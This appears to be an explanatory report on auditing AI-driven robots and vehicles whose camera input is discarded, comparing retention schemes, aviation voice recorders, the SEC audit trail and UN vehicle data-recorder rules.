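# Auditing AI Decisions Made on Data That Is Never Stored

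## How a system can decide on data it does not keep

Many AI systems act on data that nobody stores. A camera or microphone delivers a reading, software computes a response, and the next reading overwrites the old one in memory, often within a fraction of a second. Driver-assistance systems, delivery robots, police cameras that scan faces in a crowd, and filters that check messages as they pass through a network can all work this way. *Ephemeral input* is data that a system uses for a decision and then discards without storing.

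After an accident or a wrongful police stop, an investigator may have the machine, the witnesses and some log files, but not the image or sound to which the machine responded. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the investigator's job as reconstructing what an AI system did, why it behaved that way and which part of it contributed to the outcome. When the input was not stored, how much anyone can reconstruct depends on what the *operator*, the organisation that runs the system and controls its records, chose to keep instead.

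### One frame, from light to movement

One example is a pavement delivery robot with a single camera. Real ones carry more. Those run by Starship Technologies have twelve, according to the company's help page, *What can we help you with?*. The example robot's camera takes thirty pictures, or frames, a second, each 1920 by 1080 pixels. Each pixel needs three bytes, one each for red, green and blue, so a frame takes up 6.2 megabytes, and a new one arrives every 33 milliseconds.

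The sensor collects light, then electronics read out the values and pass them to the computer. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), a study of robots controlled by models that turn images into movements, timed these stages by pointing a camera at a clock on a screen. Readout took about 33 milliseconds, and the camera's timestamp was about 18 milliseconds off from when the image formed. At thirty frames a second, that 18-millisecond error is about half the time between frames, enough for a log that looks precise to match an event with the wrong picture.

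A program called the camera driver puts the frame into a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory. *R-TOD* (2020) presents a design for a fast object detector in self-driving cars. The detector's software waits for a frame, takes the full buffer out of the queue, and puts back an "empty" one for the driver to fill. An "empty" buffer may still hold an old picture, which the robot loses when the driver writes over it. A few buffers used in rotation form a *ring buffer*, a fixed block of memory in which the newest data overwrites the oldest. If the delivery robot has four buffers, they take up 25 megabytes and hold the last 133 milliseconds of video.

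Ring buffers can be much larger than this. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. The recorder fills a fixed number of log records in order, then starts overwriting them from record one. It could cover weeks, but anyone who wants the data still has to retrieve it before the recorder overwrites it.

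Software usually shrinks the frame and rescales its pixel values before the model can use it. The model, a neural network that finds objects, then lists each object with its location and a confidence score. A planning program uses the list to plot a path and sends commands to the motors. After that, the robot no longer needs the frame.

Data passes through these systems quickly, though the time varies a good deal between machines. In the robot of *Catch Me If You Can* (2026), one pass through the feedback loop took 71 milliseconds, including 62 for the camera and less than two for the neural network. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) measured about 250 milliseconds from camera to located object on the small computer of an unmanned boat that collects floating waste. The boat's software attaches the camera's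 original timestamp to each object it locates, so that later programs can correct for the delay. The timestamp would also be useful to an investigator, because it can remain after the frame is gone if someone saves the output.

Speed explains why the buffers in these systems are small, but not why nobody copies their contents somewhere else first. Some systems do have almost no time to save anything. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) describes a circuit that runs a neural network at the camera. Each decision takes 34.0 milliseconds in simulation, a frame arrives every 37.5, and the circuit starts on the next frame as soon as it arrives. But *Dot-Flik* (2026) reports that a camera system monitoring insects at thirty frames a second had 12.8 milliseconds to spare in every frame.

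Once the system discards the frame, it cannot be recovered. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in an AI system by how fast it disappears. The working memory of the processor that runs the model is at the top, because the system may overwrite it within or between requests. They call recovery from that layer largely aspirational unless someone installed capture tools before the incident. Their ranking is mainly about language models, but a robot's camera buffers also belong near the top.

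### Volume, cost and privacy

Operators have three reasons for discarding the frames. The most obvious is their size. The table gives the figures for the example robot, both for raw frames and for ordinary compressed video at 8 megabits a second.

| | Raw frames | Compressed video |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 187 MB | 1 MB |
| One hour | 672 GB | 3.6 GB |
| A ten-hour working day | 6.7 TB | 36 GB |
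| The same day, 1,000 robots | 6,700 TB | 36 TB |

A fleet of a thousand robots is realistic. Coco Robotics, a delivery start-up in Los Angeles, has roughly that many, according to Fortune (2026). Raw frames from the camera would fill a one-terabyte drive in an hour and a half, but the same drive holds about 278 hours of compressed video, or four weeks of ten-hour days. Volume is therefore a strong reason not to keep raw frames, but a rather weak reason not to keep compressed video of decent quality.

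Cost, as well as volume, limits how much data can be kept. Every robot needs a drive that can withstand constant writing, and any data that must survive the loss of the robot has to be sent over a mobile network, at 8 megabits a second all day for the compressed version and about 1,500 for the raw one. Starship Technologies (2025) economises, according to its privacy policy, by recording onto the robot's own drive and sending only selected sections to the company's servers, for mapping, software testing, incident analysis and safety work.

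Privacy is a different kind of reason not to keep data, because cheaper storage makes the privacy problem worse. A pavement robot films people who never agreed to it, and the footage can be passed on to others. 404 Media reported on emails in which Serve Robotics, another delivery company, volunteered robot footage to the Los Angeles police, then sent it months later in response to a subpoena. Removing names does not fully solve the problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

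Starship's policy lists its precautions: low-resolution recordings, some cameras that show only knee level and below, and various ways of obscuring the picture. The company deletes recordings on the robots after 30 days, usually sooner, and most uploaded images after 90 days. According to its help page, high-resolution images from autonomous driving generally stay on the robot only for a very short time. If the navigation software uses those sharper images, the recordings that remain show less detail than the images the software used to make its decisions.

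Other operators have different retention rules. Knightscope, which makes security robots, keeps raw video on the robot for at most 30 days before overwriting it, and saves clips from detection alerts separately. According to Serve Robotics' *Privacy Notice* (2026), its cameras continuously "record or otherwise monitor" their surroundings, while its microphones record only when particular events trigger them. The notice sets no fixed retention period for robot data; the period depends on the law, the company's contracts and its need to defend claims. "Never stored" is a matter of degree, since a single machine can discard its sharpest images immediately but keep blurred video of the same street for a month.

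### The clipped cane

The example robot is at the strict end of this range and stores no video. One afternoon, its wheel knocks a pedestrian's white cane to the ground, and the robot drives on. The bump is too slight for the software to treat as a collision, so nothing triggers a recording. When the pedestrian phones the operator an hour later, 108,000 more frames have passed through the four buffers.

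Several explanations fit these facts, and someone watching from the pavement could not tell them apart. Low sun may have washed out the picture. The picture may have been clear but the model found no cane in it, which would be a *missed detection*, or false negative, where the system should have responded and did not. The model may have found the cane and the planner predicted that it would swing out of the way. Somebody may also have been pointing a laser at the lens.

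A cane is also hard to see. Suppose it is 13 millimetres thick and the camera covers a strip four metres wide at the cane's distance. The cane is then six pixels wide in the full frame, and two pixels wide after software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels across. An auditor with a low-resolution copy could look exactly where the cane was and not see it, and still not know whether the model also failed to detect it.

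KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025) covers a similar real case, a collision on a pavement in West Hollywood. The man said that the robot kept blocking him, cut him off and then backed into his scooter. Video of the encounter exists, but it shows the robot only from the outside, not what its software had detected.

Accounts of an incident can differ widely, as they did after a collision in Tallinn on 26 October 2026. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, the robot went onto a crossing against a red light, a bus driver braked sharply, and up to nine passengers were injured. The city's transport company alleged that the robot had left the scene before the police came. Starship answered that its telemetry, the status data a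 robot sends back to its operator, showed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) quotes a board member of the transport company as saying that the police would have to establish what happened.

The transport company published its video of the collision, according to *Естонија* (2026), a report by the Macedonian broadcaster Sitel. Starship said the robot misread the red light because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals. The video helps show where the robot was, but it cannot confirm that explanation. To check it, an outsider needs the robot's own camera frames, or at least the same model and a good reconstruction of the crossing after dark.

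### What an audit asks

Accident investigators traditionally ask what happened, why, and what to change to prevent a recurrence (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation*). When the input is gone, the first two questions split into four narrower ones.

The frame would show directly what reached the sensor. Without it, an investigator turns to shop cameras, the angle of the sun, the state of the lens and the people who were there. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) rehearsed this kind of work in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and others interviewed them and compared the testimony with the robot's log. Even witnesses who saw where the cane was could hardly tell whether glare hid it from a camera near the ground.

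The useful evidence of how the system interpreted its input is the model's output and the planner's choice. The 2020 paper illustrates this with an invented case in which an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot raises no alarm. The robot's recorder has no entry for the fall, but the investigators work out why the alarm failed from its records of repeated lost connections to the home's sensor hub and camera data that appears faulty. They can learn from the missing entry only because the recorder had been running for the previous 24 hours. The delivery robot logs no detections, so a missing entry for the cane would not show whether the robot had detected it.

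The standard way to test whether a system would repeat its behaviour is *replay*, which means running the same software again on a recorded or reconstructed input. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the result may also depend on the model version, the preprocessing, the settings and the random seed, a number that fixes the program's chance choices. If the robot is updated the night after the accident, the investigator could end up testing different software. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact version that produced it. Even then, a replay in which the robot avoids the cane does not rule out a fault, because the reconstructed picture may lack the glare that caused the failure.

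An auditor needs to know whether the record is complete and unaltered. A *hash*, a short fixed-length fingerprint computed from data, helps show that a record is unaltered, because the hash changes if the data changes. The kind of hash matters. The draft standard for the ethical black box specifies a non-cryptographic hash, which catches accidental damage, but a person who edits a record can compute a new hash to match. A hash of a single record also can't reveal that another record was left out. Detecting that requires hashes that depend on one another. Winfield and colleagues note that the family in their invented case would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what went wrong. The pedestrian with the cane is in much the same position when the operator keeps the log.

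### Five views on what to keep

People who investigate accidents tend to want the whole stream for a limited time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) suggests something similar for software agents, with full logs kept for a default initial period and for longer if an investigation begins. Carmakers and vehicle regulators are used to keeping only the data from around an event such as a crash. Security engineers tend to favor keeping a hash of each input, which takes a few dozen bytes and does not show anyone's face. Robot builders often prefer a summary that the device computes before discarding the frame, such as a list of detected objects. People who put data protection first would keep no input and judge the system by testing it.

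People disagree about how to handle errors that nobody notices, such as the robot's failure to detect the cane. The robot's software registered no problem that afternoon, so a scheme that saves data only when the software reports a problem would save nothing. A summary of detected objects would also omit the cane.

People also disagree about who should control the record. The operator usually holds the data, decides what to release, and may have the most to lose from its release. A longer recording is of little use to outsiders who cannot access it.

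Attacks are a separate difficulty. If someone dazzles a camera with a laser or shows it a doctored sign, the clearest evidence may be in the frames the system discards. A hash of such a frame would prove that some frame existed, but it would not show the laser or the sign.

Finally, some legal rules require operators to log what their systems do, while others require them to limit and delete personal data. A court may also penalise a party that destroyed evidence it should have preserved.

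## Keeping the whole stream for a limited time

In July 2017, an Air Canada crew cleared to land at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. The airliner descended to about 100 feet and passed over two planes on the taxiway before climbing away. Its cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and overwrote the crew's conversation before airline officials learned how serious the incident was. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, still found several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of how the pilots made their decisions. *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the case.

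The argument for keeping the whole stream rests on cases like this one, because nobody knows beforehand which second will matter. Anyone who writes a rule for saving only the data around an event has to guess what the event will look like. That guess would have been wrong for the clipped cane, since the bump was too slight to count as a collision. If the robot keeps its whole stream for a day, nobody has to decide which data to save until the pedestrian phones.

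A full recording also covers the rest of the day. An auditor could run a better detector over ten hours of video, find every cane the robot passed, and count how many it missed, including those nobody complained about.

### How rolling retention works

Rolling retention means keeping all data until it reaches a certain age, then deleting it. For continuous data streams, programmers usually build it on an append-only log, a series of files to which software can add records only at the end. Each record gets a timestamp and the next number in sequence, called its offset. The example robot could write each second of compressed video as one record of about a megabyte.

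The software divides the log into segments, perhaps ten minutes long, and writes only to the newest. A background program checks the older segments every few minutes and deletes any whose last record has passed the time limit. Deleting a whole segment is much faster than removing records one by one. Apache Kafka, a widely used open-source program for message logs, works this way and has a default limit of seven days.

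A hold is an instruction to the deletion program to skip certain segments. Suppose the robot clips the cane at three o'clock and the pedestrian phones at four. The operator puts a hold on the video from half past two to half past three, which is six segments or 3.6 gigabytes, and everything else expires on schedule. The software needs this function whether or not a court orders the hold. Kafka cannot hold part of a log, so its users have to copy the segments elsewhere or extend the retention limit for the whole log. The hold also has to reach the robot before the segments are deleted, which may not happen if the robot is out of mobile coverage.

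Records stay in the log after they are read. Each program that reads the log keeps track of its own position, which an investigator can move back. To examine the cane incident, the investigator looks up the first offset after 2:58, starts reading there, and feeds the frames to the same version of the detector at their original speed. The investigator can then repeat the run with a newer version, or with the glare digitally reduced.

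One weakness of this replay is that compressed video loses fine detail the model received, such as a cane two pixels wide. An exact replay requires storing the shrunken frames uncompressed. At 640 by 360 pixels and three bytes per pixel, each frame takes up 0.69 megabytes, so thirty frames a second take up 75 gigabytes an hour. A one-terabyte drive holds about 13 hours of this, so the operator could keep the model's exact input for one working day and compressed video for longer.

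### Storage for the example robot

At 8 megabits a second, the compressed video adds up as follows.

| Compressed video | 24 hours | 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, recording around the clock | 86.4 GB | 2.6 TB |
| One camera, ten-hour working days | 36 GB | 1.1 TB |
| Twelve cameras, ten-hour working days | 432 GB | 13 TB |
| 1,000 one-camera robots, ten-hour working days | 36 TB | 1,080 TB |

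A month of video from one camera fits on a cheap drive. Twelve cameras at the same quality need about twelve times the storage, which may be one reason Starship records at low resolution. Like Starship's robots, the example robot can keep the log on board and send only selected parts, here the segments under a hold. However, anyone who steals the robot then has the log too.

A limit on the age of the data works differently from a limit on the amount. A log with a 24-hour age limit deletes Monday's video by Tuesday evening, even if the robot stays in its depot. A ring buffer with room for 24 hours of recording deletes nothing while the robot is off, so it would hold more than two working days. But it keeps overwriting old video while the power is on, even when nothing worth recording is happening.

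### The Alaska Airlines recording

Cockpit voice recorders have this problem. If a crash cuts the electrical power, the recorder stops and the last two hours of audio survive. After a safe landing the power stays on, so the recorder will record over the emergency unless someone switches it off, usually by pulling its circuit breaker.

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing. Nobody pulled the circuit breaker to stop the cockpit voice recorder. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said a maintenance team went to get the recorder "right at about the two-hour mark" (Cyprus Mail, *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder*, 2024). By then the recording was gone. Homendy later said that without it, investigators could not fully understand the challenges the crew had faced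 (Associated Press, 2024).

The NTSB had already listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders overwrote the sound, and it counted at least 14 more investigations with the same problem between 2018 and January 2024. It had been asking for 25-hour recorders since 2018. European rules already required them on large aircraft built after 1 January 2021, and the FAA had proposed a similar rule a month before the Alaska accident.

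The FAA's final rule took effect on 2 February 2026. Together with a law that Congress passed in May 2024, it sets these dates:

- New airliners, including any with 30 or more passenger seats, have needed a 25-hour recorder if built since 16 May 2025.
- Heavy aircraft with fewer seats need one if built from February 2027, and lighter aircraft that must carry a recorder follow in February 2029.
- Airliners already in service must have one by May 2030.

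Many planes can therefore keep flying with two-hour recorders for several more years, partly because of the cost of replacing them. The longer recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the price of a new aircraft. Replacing the recorders on all 23,273 existing aircraft that the FAA counted would cost about $582 million for the equipment alone, because each owner would have to buy a new unit. Robot makers would also spend less by installing a larger drive at the start than by replacing a smaller one later.

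A longer recording gives people more time to act, but somebody still has to stop it from being overwritten. In its final report on the Alaska accident, the NTSB (2025) called for better airline procedures as well as 25-hour recorders.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Much of the data market regulators needed still existed, but it was spread across many organisations and they could not combine it.

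On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and then recovered. More than 300 stocks and funds fell by over 60%. Some shares that had cost $30 or more moments earlier sold for a penny or less. Many traders suspected that buyers had suddenly withdrawn. To check, investigators needed the order books, which list every outstanding offer to buy or sell at each price.

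When the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock market, adopted a new rule on trading records, it explained why its staff had found the existing records hard to work with (SEC, 2012). One long-standing source, the records it requested from brokers, left out cancelled orders and unfilled offers, and usually gave the date of a completed trade but not the time. A robot that logged its motor commands but not its camera input would leave a similar gap.

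Other records did include orders, but each exchange or regulator had its own format. Staff could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. Some exchanges could not supply order books at all. Staff eventually spent nearly five months combining more than 5.3 billion records from four exchanges, which covered an estimated 90% of the day's activity.

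The futures market regulator, meanwhile, had a detailed analysis of the full order book for one important futures contract by early July. When the two agencies combined their results, they saw that buyers had withdrawn from that contract before they withdrew from the stocks. They could tell which happened first only because they had aligned the timing of both markets.

An inquiry into the Tallinn collision would face a small version of the same problem. The bus video and the robot's telemetry are timed by different clocks, and an error of a few seconds could change whether the robot seems to enter the crossing before or after the bus brakes. Complete recordings are much more useful when the machines making them share a time source.

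The SEC responded with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that follows every order in US-listed stocks and options from its creation to its execution or cancellation. The 2012 rule required the exchanges to build it. They reported it fully working only in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The SEC believes such a database would have greatly shortened the 2010 investigation. The trail has also helped uncover at least one slower fraud, a trading scheme that lasted years and made at least $47 million in illegal profits, according to CAT LLC (2026), the company through which the exchanges run the trail.

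The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is still running in 2026, but its management may change. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) told staff to draft a rule that would repeal the 2012 rule and have exchanges and brokers report to the SEC or a body it chooses, using the existing equipment. Atkins expected the change to take until late 2027. According to Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), the proposal the SEC published in November would bring the trail under the agency's direct control.

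### Cost

The audit trail is also the best evidence for the objection that keeping everything costs too much. In 2016 the SEC expected 58 billion records a day and running costs of about $56 million a year. In early 2026 the trail received an average of 788 billion events a day. The original 2025 budget was $249 million. After a series of cuts, CAT LLC's latest 2026 budget was $147 million.

Some of the savings come from shorter retention. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) cut the general retention requirement from six years to three. It also allows some options quotes to be deleted after six months and intermediate processing files after 15 days. A robot operator could similarly set different limits for different data, such as a day for exact frames and a month for compressed video.

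However, deleting data does not always save much more than moving it to cheaper storage. CAT LLC estimated that deleting data after three years would save $8.8 million to $12 million a year, while moving it to a slower archive until it was five years old would save $7.2 million to $9.8 million. The SEC gave up two years of records to save roughly $2 million more a year.

### Leaks and surveillance

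Anything an operator stores can leak, and stored video can be used to track people who have nothing to do with an accident. Serve Robotics' emails with the Los Angeles police show how footage from a delivery robot can end up in a criminal investigation.

Pilots' unions and individuals raised similar concerns in comments on the FAA's proposal for 25-hour recorders. They warned that employers or prosecutors might misuse the recordings, that crews would speak less openly, and that a recording might expose conversations from earlier, unrelated flights. The FAA replied that its regulations bar it from using the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. But it does not control what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back, so the concern about employers remains. People on a pavement are in a weaker position than pilots because they have no union and may not know that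 the robot is recording.

A short time limit reduces both risks, because a thief or a police force can get only what still exists. Encryption helps with theft, but if the operator holds the key, the operator can still watch the video or hand it over. It is safer for an outside body, such as an accident investigation agency, to control the key. The robot encrypts each ten-minute segment of video with a new key, encrypts that key so that only the outside body can unlock it, and erases the unencrypted copy of the key. The operator stores the encrypted video, so neither party can watch it without the other. After a complaint, the outside body unlocks only the key for the relevant ten minutes.

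The outside body could also misuse or lose its key, so it is safer to divide the key among several holders. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published a method for this in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is a number, and a computer draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Three holders each get a different point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read the key where it crosses the axis. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Practical versions apply the same idea using modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

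Removing names is another option. The audit trail no longer collects customers' names, addresses or birth years. Regulators follow a coded identifier through the trades and ask the broker for a name when they need one. This works less well for video, in which the face and the white cane are part of the evidence. If the video were encrypted, engineers could not use it to improve the robot, and keeping a second, readable copy for them would largely defeat the protection.

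### When the limit runs out first

A short limit protects passers-by but gives them less time to complain. An operator that keeps video for 24 hours can help a pedestrian who phones after an hour, but not one who spends two days in hospital first. Thirty days would be long enough for the pedestrian in hospital, but not for one whose lawyer writes in the sixth week. Even three years can be too short. When the SEC shortened retention for the audit trail, it acknowledged that its staff use older data and that the time limit for bringing a federal securities fraud case is generally five years.

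Keeping the video longer would help, and so would placing a hold on it sooner. The robot could carry an identification number and a phone number large enough to read as it drives away, with a version that a blind pedestrian's phone can pick up. The hold should start as soon as a complaint arrives, before anyone at the company decides whether it has merit. If staff investigate first, the video may be gone from a 24-hour log by the time they decide.

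## Keeping only the period around an event

A hold saves part of a stream that the operator is already storing, but most cars keep just the last few seconds of data in memory and save them only if something happens, such as an airbag firing. The condition that causes the save is called a *trigger*, and the saved period before and after it is the *event window*.

Vehicle regulators and manufacturers like this arrangement because it stores little data. The car doesn't need a large drive and keeps no record of an ordinary day, and a crash investigator gets a short file instead of ten hours of video to search. But a trigger can miss the moment that matters, as in the case of the clipped cane.

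### From buffer to saved file

Suppose the example robot saves the seven seconds before a trigger and the seven seconds after it. Its four frame buffers hold only 133 milliseconds, so it needs a larger ring buffer of 210 frames. This buffer takes 1.3 gigabytes of working memory for raw frames, or 7 megabytes for compressed video.

While the robot drives, a small program compares every reading from the motion sensor with the trigger threshold. When a reading passes the threshold, the program records the time and protects the seven seconds of data already in the buffer. Recording continues in a second area for another seven seconds. The software then copies both parts to permanent memory, which keeps its contents without power, and marks the file as complete.

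The whole window takes up 14 megabytes compressed, or 2.6 gigabytes raw. The shrunken frames that form the model's exact input take up 290 megabytes uncompressed. A one-terabyte drive holds about 3,400 windows in this form, or 13 hours of continuous recording. Selective recording therefore makes exact replay much more practical.

A violent crash may cut the power before the copying ends, so the recorder needs enough stored energy to finish it. It also needs a rule for what to overwrite once permanent memory is full. Otherwise, a recording triggered by a pothole on the way back to the depot could overwrite the recording of a collision. To prevent this, the software locks the recording of an important event so that later ones cannot replace it.

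### The recorder in an ordinary car

An *event data recorder* (EDR) is a vehicle function that saves a few seconds of driving data around a crash. EU law has required one in every new car since July 2024. The technical rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), a text for cars and vans from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle standards also apply in many countries outside Europe. The recorder must save an event if any of these things happens:

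- The car's forward or backward speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.
- Its sideways speed changes by the same amount in the same time.
- An airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset fires.
- A device that protects people outside the car, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates.

Braking alone is too gentle to meet the first condition. Even very hard braking, at about 1 g, slows a car by only 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds. Hitting a pedestrian may not meet it either. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram person at 50 km/h and carries them along, the car slows by about 2.4 km/h. The pop-up bonnet would trigger a recording, but the regulation does not require cars to have one. A car without such a device could hit a pedestrian and save no data unless an airbag fired. The example robot travels at 6 km/h, so it could hit a wall and stop instantly without reaching the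 threshold.

For the five seconds before the crash, the recorder keeps the car's speed, the positions of the accelerator and steering wheel, whether the driver was braking, and the status of driver aids such as automatic emergency braking. It samples each of these twice a second. At 50 km/h a car travels seven metres between samples, so the recorder can miss a brief touch of the brake. During the crash it records the change in speed 100 times a second, for up to a quarter of a second.

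Regulators want recorders to store more detail. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, the UN working group on recorders decided in March 2026 that the next version would use ten samples a second. Manufacturers had objected to the work involved, and in June the two sides still disagreed about some sampling rates. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lengthened the pre-crash record from five seconds to 20 in a December 2024 rule, also at ten samples a second. Five seconds was often too short to include the start of a driver's attempt to avoid the crash.

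The right length for the period depends on the data. In mid-2026, carmakers and parts suppliers proposed that the recorder should keep drowsiness warnings from the ten minutes before a collision and distraction warnings from the four minutes before it. A list of warnings takes up almost no space, while ten minutes of video from one camera would need 600 megabytes.

The European recorder deliberately stores no sound, video or location, nothing that identifies the driver or the car, and not even the date and time of the crash. The nearest thing to a date in the required data is a count of how many times someone has switched the car on. If the count was 4,210 at the crash and is 4,211 when an investigator downloads the file, someone has switched the car on once since the crash.

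These exclusions protect privacy, and the recorder does not need the missing data for its main purpose, which is to help people study crashes and how well airbags and seat belts work. The recorder is much less useful for explaining a decision based on a camera image. Its file can show that automatic emergency braking was working and did not engage, but not whether glare blinded the camera or the software missed a pedestrian in a clear picture.

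The regulation's rules on overwriting are worth copying, though. Permanent memory must have room for at least three events. Once it is full, a new event normally replaces the oldest, although a manufacturer may choose another order if it tells the authorities. The recorder locks every event in which an airbag or pop-up bonnet deployed, and these events can overwrite any unlocked one. The regulation also requires that nobody can switch the recorder off.

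### Pictures for automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations are in two texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, because countries belong to two different treaties on vehicle standards. Both require a *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD), which records what the driving system did and when.

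The DSSAD combines two kinds of record. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes a running log of time-stamped events, such as the driving system switching on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, or responding to a failure. A collision or other trigger adds a detailed window of the vehicle's movements and sensor data. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary from the British transport research company TRL, explains that the log can confirm that the software was driving, in which case the manufacturer or another responsible company would be liable instead of the person in the car. The window helps investigators work out what happened and how the software responded.

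The window must also include images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, under a correction described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The original draft of the global text left blank the field for whether images were compulsory, and the recorder group settled on "Mandatory" only in spring 2026. At its February meeting, the group had approved definitions for another element, the objects that the driving system detected.

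| | EDR, cars and vans | DSSAD |
|---|---|---|
| Running log | None | Time-stamped events, such as the system switching on or off |
| What saves a window | Sudden change of speed, airbag, pop-up bonnet | Collision or other triggering event |
| Length | Mostly 5 seconds before and a fraction of a second after | For images, 7 seconds before and 7 seconds after |
| Images | Excluded | Required |
| Date and time | Excluded | Recorded |

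The images are the biggest improvement for an auditor. If a car had clipped the cane and saved the data from just before and after, an investigator could check the images for glare, a laser or the cane itself, and compare them with the objects the software had listed. The images may not be enough for an exact replay, because the model's input may have come from several cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

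Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. Global Technical Regulation 26 needs a further step in each country. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members of the treaty behind it, including the United States, are expected to start bringing some or all of the text into their own rules, and any country that cannot do so must explain why in writing.

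Neither recorder rule would have helped the pedestrian with the cane. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and two classes of light vehicle. The UN's experts concluded that delivery robots might need their own category in future.

US carmakers supported the global regulation but had doubts about the recorder. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), complained that the draft would give "authorized entities" access to data without defining the term, and that drivers' location data might appear on the car's infotainment screen. It also warned that the recordings, together with the safety documents the regulation requires, would give people who sue manufacturers a great deal of evidence. Showing location data on a shared screen is a privacy problem. The fear of lawsuits is a weaker reason to record less, because the recorder is partly meant to show who was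 at fault.

### The argument over near misses

All the EDR's triggers depend on an impact or a safety device firing. The European Commission wanted the DSSAD to save some data when nothing had been hit. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, a list of the UN forum's working papers, includes several Commission proposals from late 2025 for a trigger based on *time to collision*. Time to collision is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. A robot three metres from a pedestrian and approaching at 1.5 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. If the figure falls below a set value, the recorder saves the window even if the two never touch.

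Carmakers and suppliers responded with a position paper and their own amendments. A common objection to time to collision is that no single value suits every situation. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for technology companies, made this point about earlier proposals for how automated vehicles should drive, arguing that a fixed value does not account for differences in speed, brakes and reaction time.

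The objection is sound. At 6 km/h, the robot is 3.3 metres from an obstacle when the time to collision is two seconds, and it can stop in less than one metre. At 100 km/h, a car is 56 metres away at the same time to collision, about the distance it needs to stop with hard braking and no delay. A two-second threshold would therefore fill the robot's memory with recordings of people walking past, but might save the car's data only when a crash was almost certain.

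A different formula largely fixes this. The *deceleration rate to avoid the crash*, one of several measures named in TRL's *Minimum Dataset Specification*, is how hard a vehicle must brake to avoid hitting what is in front of it. For a vehicle approaching at speed *v* with a gap *d*, it is *v*² / (2*d*). The robot in this example needs to brake gently, at 0.4 metres per second squared, while the car needs 6.9, close to the limit of its tyres on a dry road. A single threshold of perhaps 4 would separate them.

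However, neither formula helps with a missed detection, because the software calculates both from the objects it has found. If it does not find the cane, it has no distance to put into the formula, and the trigger does not fire. A near-miss trigger would catch this error only if it used a separate sensor, such as a cheap ultrasonic one that measures the distance to whatever is in front of the wheel.

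The UN working group has put near misses into a second phase of work. At its March 2026 meeting, members wanted to clarify what counts as a near miss and how recording one would improve safety. Proposed changes to the automated driving rules are due by the end of October 2027, and the final milestone is a year later.

Heavy vehicles have the opposite problem, with triggers that fire too often. A 40-tonne lorry that hits a stationary car at 50 km/h slows by less than 2 km/h, so the threshold for cars would miss the crash. The recorder rules for lorries and buses use other triggers, including sudden deceleration, activation of a safety system and the vehicle's last stop. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), by the international carmakers' association OICA and the European suppliers' association CLEPA, argues that all three are unreliable signs of a crash. It says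 sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for a recorder that has to keep detailed data for several months. The two associations would rely on a detected collision, together with an airbag signal or a new independent trigger.

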